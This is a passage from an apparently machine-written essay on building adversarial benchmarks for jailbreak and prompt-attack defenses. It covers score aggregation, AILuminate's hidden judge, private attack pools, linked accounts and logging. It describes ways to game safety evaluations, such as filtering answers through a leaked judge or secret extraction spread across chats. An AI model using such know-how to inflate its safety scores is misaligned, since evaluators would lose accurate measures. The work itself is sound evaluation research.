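On the original target, repeated attempts raise the attack's success rate from 12% to 49%. Plain repetition reaches 27%, so the attack itself adds only 22 points. The attack transfers weakly to the unseen target, where it leads plain repetition by 6 points after 50 attempts. If only the attack reaches 44 of the goals and only plain repetition reaches another 20, the margin of error on that lead is about 4 points.

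The confirmed score of 49% estimates how well the attack would do on other goals of the same kind, which is what a public ranking is supposed to show. An attacker who wants one of the practice goals and faces the original target may well do better.

### Which attacks should count against a defense?

A defense gets a separate score $s_a(f)$ against each attack a in a pool A, and there are several ways to combine them:

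$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}s_a(f)\ \ge\ \min_{a\in A}s_a(f)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}s_a(f,z_i)$$

An adversarial benchmark can average a defense's scores over all attacks, report its score against the single most effective attack, or count only the goals on which the defense withstands every attack.

The 2017 contest ranked defenses by their average score. The winner classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average but only 11.8% against its most effective opponent. The defense with the best result against its most effective opponent, 53.6%, finished 24th. The score against the most effective opponent is the most relevant for a defense that will face persistent attackers, since they can try one attack after another on the same goal. The average is still useful for describing how a defense performs against attackers who don't know which attack to choose.

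The next year's contest used the stricter approach. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), published before the contest began, describes the scoring plan. A defense's score on each image was the size of the smallest successful change found by any of the five leading attacks, and its overall score was the median across images. Attacks could query a classifier up to 1,000 times per image but saw only its decision.

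The plan also called for new test images over time. Entrants could submit once a day in each track, and the organizers scored each submission on 200 images. The organizers chose the leading entries in periodic rounds, using different secret images each time, and kept 500 unused images for the final. To save computing time, they began each periodic round by eliminating half the entries using only ten images. That is a tiny sample, although testing every entry against many opponents makes the elimination less arbitrary.

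### Hidden prompts and a hidden judge

AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, keeps its official prompts and its judge secret. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones, drawn at random from the same collection. They also prepared reserve prompts, which can replace some of the official ones and reveal overfitting. MLCommons lists version 1.0, the one described in the paper, as its current safety benchmark. Its website describes all the practice prompts as public, but according to the paper, only a tenth were public and the rest were available on request.

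The judge is a group of language models whose identities and voting rule MLCommons keeps secret. If these were public, a developer could use the same judge to filter a system's answers and get a perfect score without making the system perfectly safe. The rules also discourage changes that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and developers who break the rules risk a permanent ban.

Ghosh and colleagues report that they did not adopt one obvious protection, a strict limit on the number of evaluations per developer. How much such a limit would help depends on which grade the developer wants. With 12,000 prompts, the margin on one frozen system's overall score is about 1 point, but the top grade requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1%. For a single type of hazard, that means at most one unsafe answer to 1,000 prompts.

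A system with a true rate of 0.3% would meet that standard 20% of the time. If a developer tested five such systems and their results were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one passed. The judge's mistakes may matter more than this luck. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error, and adding prompts would not remove them.

AILuminate tests systems with single prompts from ordinary users and users with a basic knowledge of AI safety, not from experts who adapt to the system. This limit matters because in an early experiment by the company PRISM Eval, which Ghosh and colleagues also report, automated optimization raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

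Version 0.5 of MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark measured how much a system's safety fell under attack. Its baseline for text came from 1,200 publicly available prompts, which developers could have trained on. The drop in safety can also mislead when reported alone. A system whose unsafe rate rises from 60% to 65% under attack has a smaller drop than one whose rate rises from 2% to 12%, but it is far less safe. Any ranking based on the drop should show the unsafe rates both before and under attack.

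### A fixed attack pool and an adaptive attacker

A benchmark for defenses should have a private pool of attacks, with new ones for each final test. Public contests can supply these attacks. The organizer should divide the pool into practice and final sets by type of attack, not at random. A random split would almost certainly have put some of the Arena's 63 near-identical attacks in both sets. A defense that detected their shared wording would then have looked robust to new attacks.

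With 400 hidden goals and 20 submissions, an exact count of the possible score histories shows that the Ladder's error is at most about 24 points. Publishing only three scores, each rounded to the nearest 5 points, lowers that bound to about 14, so a strict cap on submissions gives the better guarantee for a benchmark of this size. Neither bound has to be very tight if the ranking depends on a separate final test, where one frozen defense has a margin of error of 7 points, because the feedback then only has to be good enough to guide development.

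Even new attacks from a private pool weren't designed to beat the defense being tested. A separate, adaptive evaluation should give skilled people and automated attackers access to the frozen defense, with practice goals and a stated number of queries and amount of computing. They should then run their finished attacks on unseen goals. The benchmark should report this result beside the fixed-pool score rather than average the two, because the fixed pool allows a fair comparison between defenses and the adaptive evaluation can find weaknesses that the pool misses.

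Both tests need a measure of usefulness, or a system that refuses everything will win. The SaTML organizers checked defenses on ordinary questions, inspected them by hand, and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted. Attackers later broke all 44 at least once.

### Linked accounts, logs and used goals

Entrants who can open more accounts can get around limits on submissions or feedback, as Zheng showed for the Ladder. Organizers should therefore verify identities and make each organization share one budget with its contractors and partners. Organizers can't detect every private exchange of scores, which is another reason to keep the final goals hidden.

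Linked accounts can distort a contest in other ways. In the SaTML contest, each team that broke a defense reduced that defense's value by 15%, both for its defender and for everyone who had broken it. Someone who used five accounts to break the same defense would have cut its value by 56%. The organizers gave teams no points for breaking their own defenses, but a team could have entered an easy defense under another name and broken it in one chat.

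Detailed logs make some of these problems easier to find. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterward because the original experimenters didn't save enough detail. A useful log would record each attempt's account, time, goal, full conversation and cost, the exact versions of the attack and target, and every judge's verdict. It should also mark whether the attempt was practice or part of the final test.

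The SaTML organizers published records of 137,063 chats with most of this information, including the responses before and after each filter. The success labels could still mislead, because some attackers extracted a secret one character at a time over several chats, and only the last chat was labeled a success. Linking related chats would have preserved the real number of attempts.

Once entrants learn the result for an individual goal, the organizer should move that goal to the practice set. Four final tests a year with 400 goals each would use 1,600 goals. An organizer that releases only overall scores reveals less and could reuse the goals a little longer, but the guarantee weakens with every score. If the target runs on a developer's own servers, it is safest to retire the goals after one test, because testing sends the prompts to the developer, which Ghosh and colleagues list among the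 ways a benchmark can fail.

### What the design costs

Secrecy makes results harder to check. Nobody outside MLCommons can confirm that AILuminate's hidden judge treats all systems equally, and the judge's errors may be large. An organizer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden goals before the test and release the goals after retiring them. Outsiders could then check that the goals hadn't changed and use their own judges to score saved responses. The SaTML organizers released their attack data because they judged the risks of such a narrow task to be small. Working attacks that achieve dangerous goals would need tighter control, perhaps with access limited to a few independent auditors.

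Developers also lose useful feedback, because they can't see from a rounded total whether a defense failed on phishing or malware. Detailed results on practice goals can make up for this, but they may mislead developers if those goals are much easier than the hidden ones. Both sets of goals should therefore come from the same source.

New goals make it harder to track progress. If the rate at which a system resists attacks falls from 70% to 64% between two sets of 400 goals, the new goals may be harder, and sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 6 points. The organizer can rerun several frozen older systems on the new goals to estimate the change in difficulty. Adding more older systems helps only up to a point, because they are all tested on the same sample of goals.

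AILuminate grades systems relative to a reference based on the two safest small open models. This corrects for some differences in difficulty and some of the judge's errors. But measuring progress requires a fixed reference, and MLCommons expects this one to improve over time, so a system could get a lower grade later without becoming less safe.

Item response theory, a statistical method common in standardized testing, may be a better way to connect different sets of goals. It estimates each item's difficulty together with each test taker's ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

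The method might also link old and new attack goals, but this is an inference from that work, and it would require running some systems on both tests. The savings also carry a risk on a competitive leaderboard. If the method keeps choosing the same few informative items, developers may tune their systems to handle those items and little else.

In the worked example, the full design requires 80,000 responses, because 50 attempts on 400 goals with two targets produce 40,000 for the attack and another 40,000 for plain requests. Two judges then have to give 160,000 verdicts in total. Later entries can reuse the plain-request results as long as the targets and goals stay the same. If the organizer needs to collect fewer responses, cutting the attempts from 50 to 10 removes 80% of them and leaves the margin of error from sampling goals unchanged, but the benchmark then no longer measures more persistent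 attackers. Cutting the goals from 400 to 80 removes just as many responses but more than doubles that margin, from 7 points to 15.
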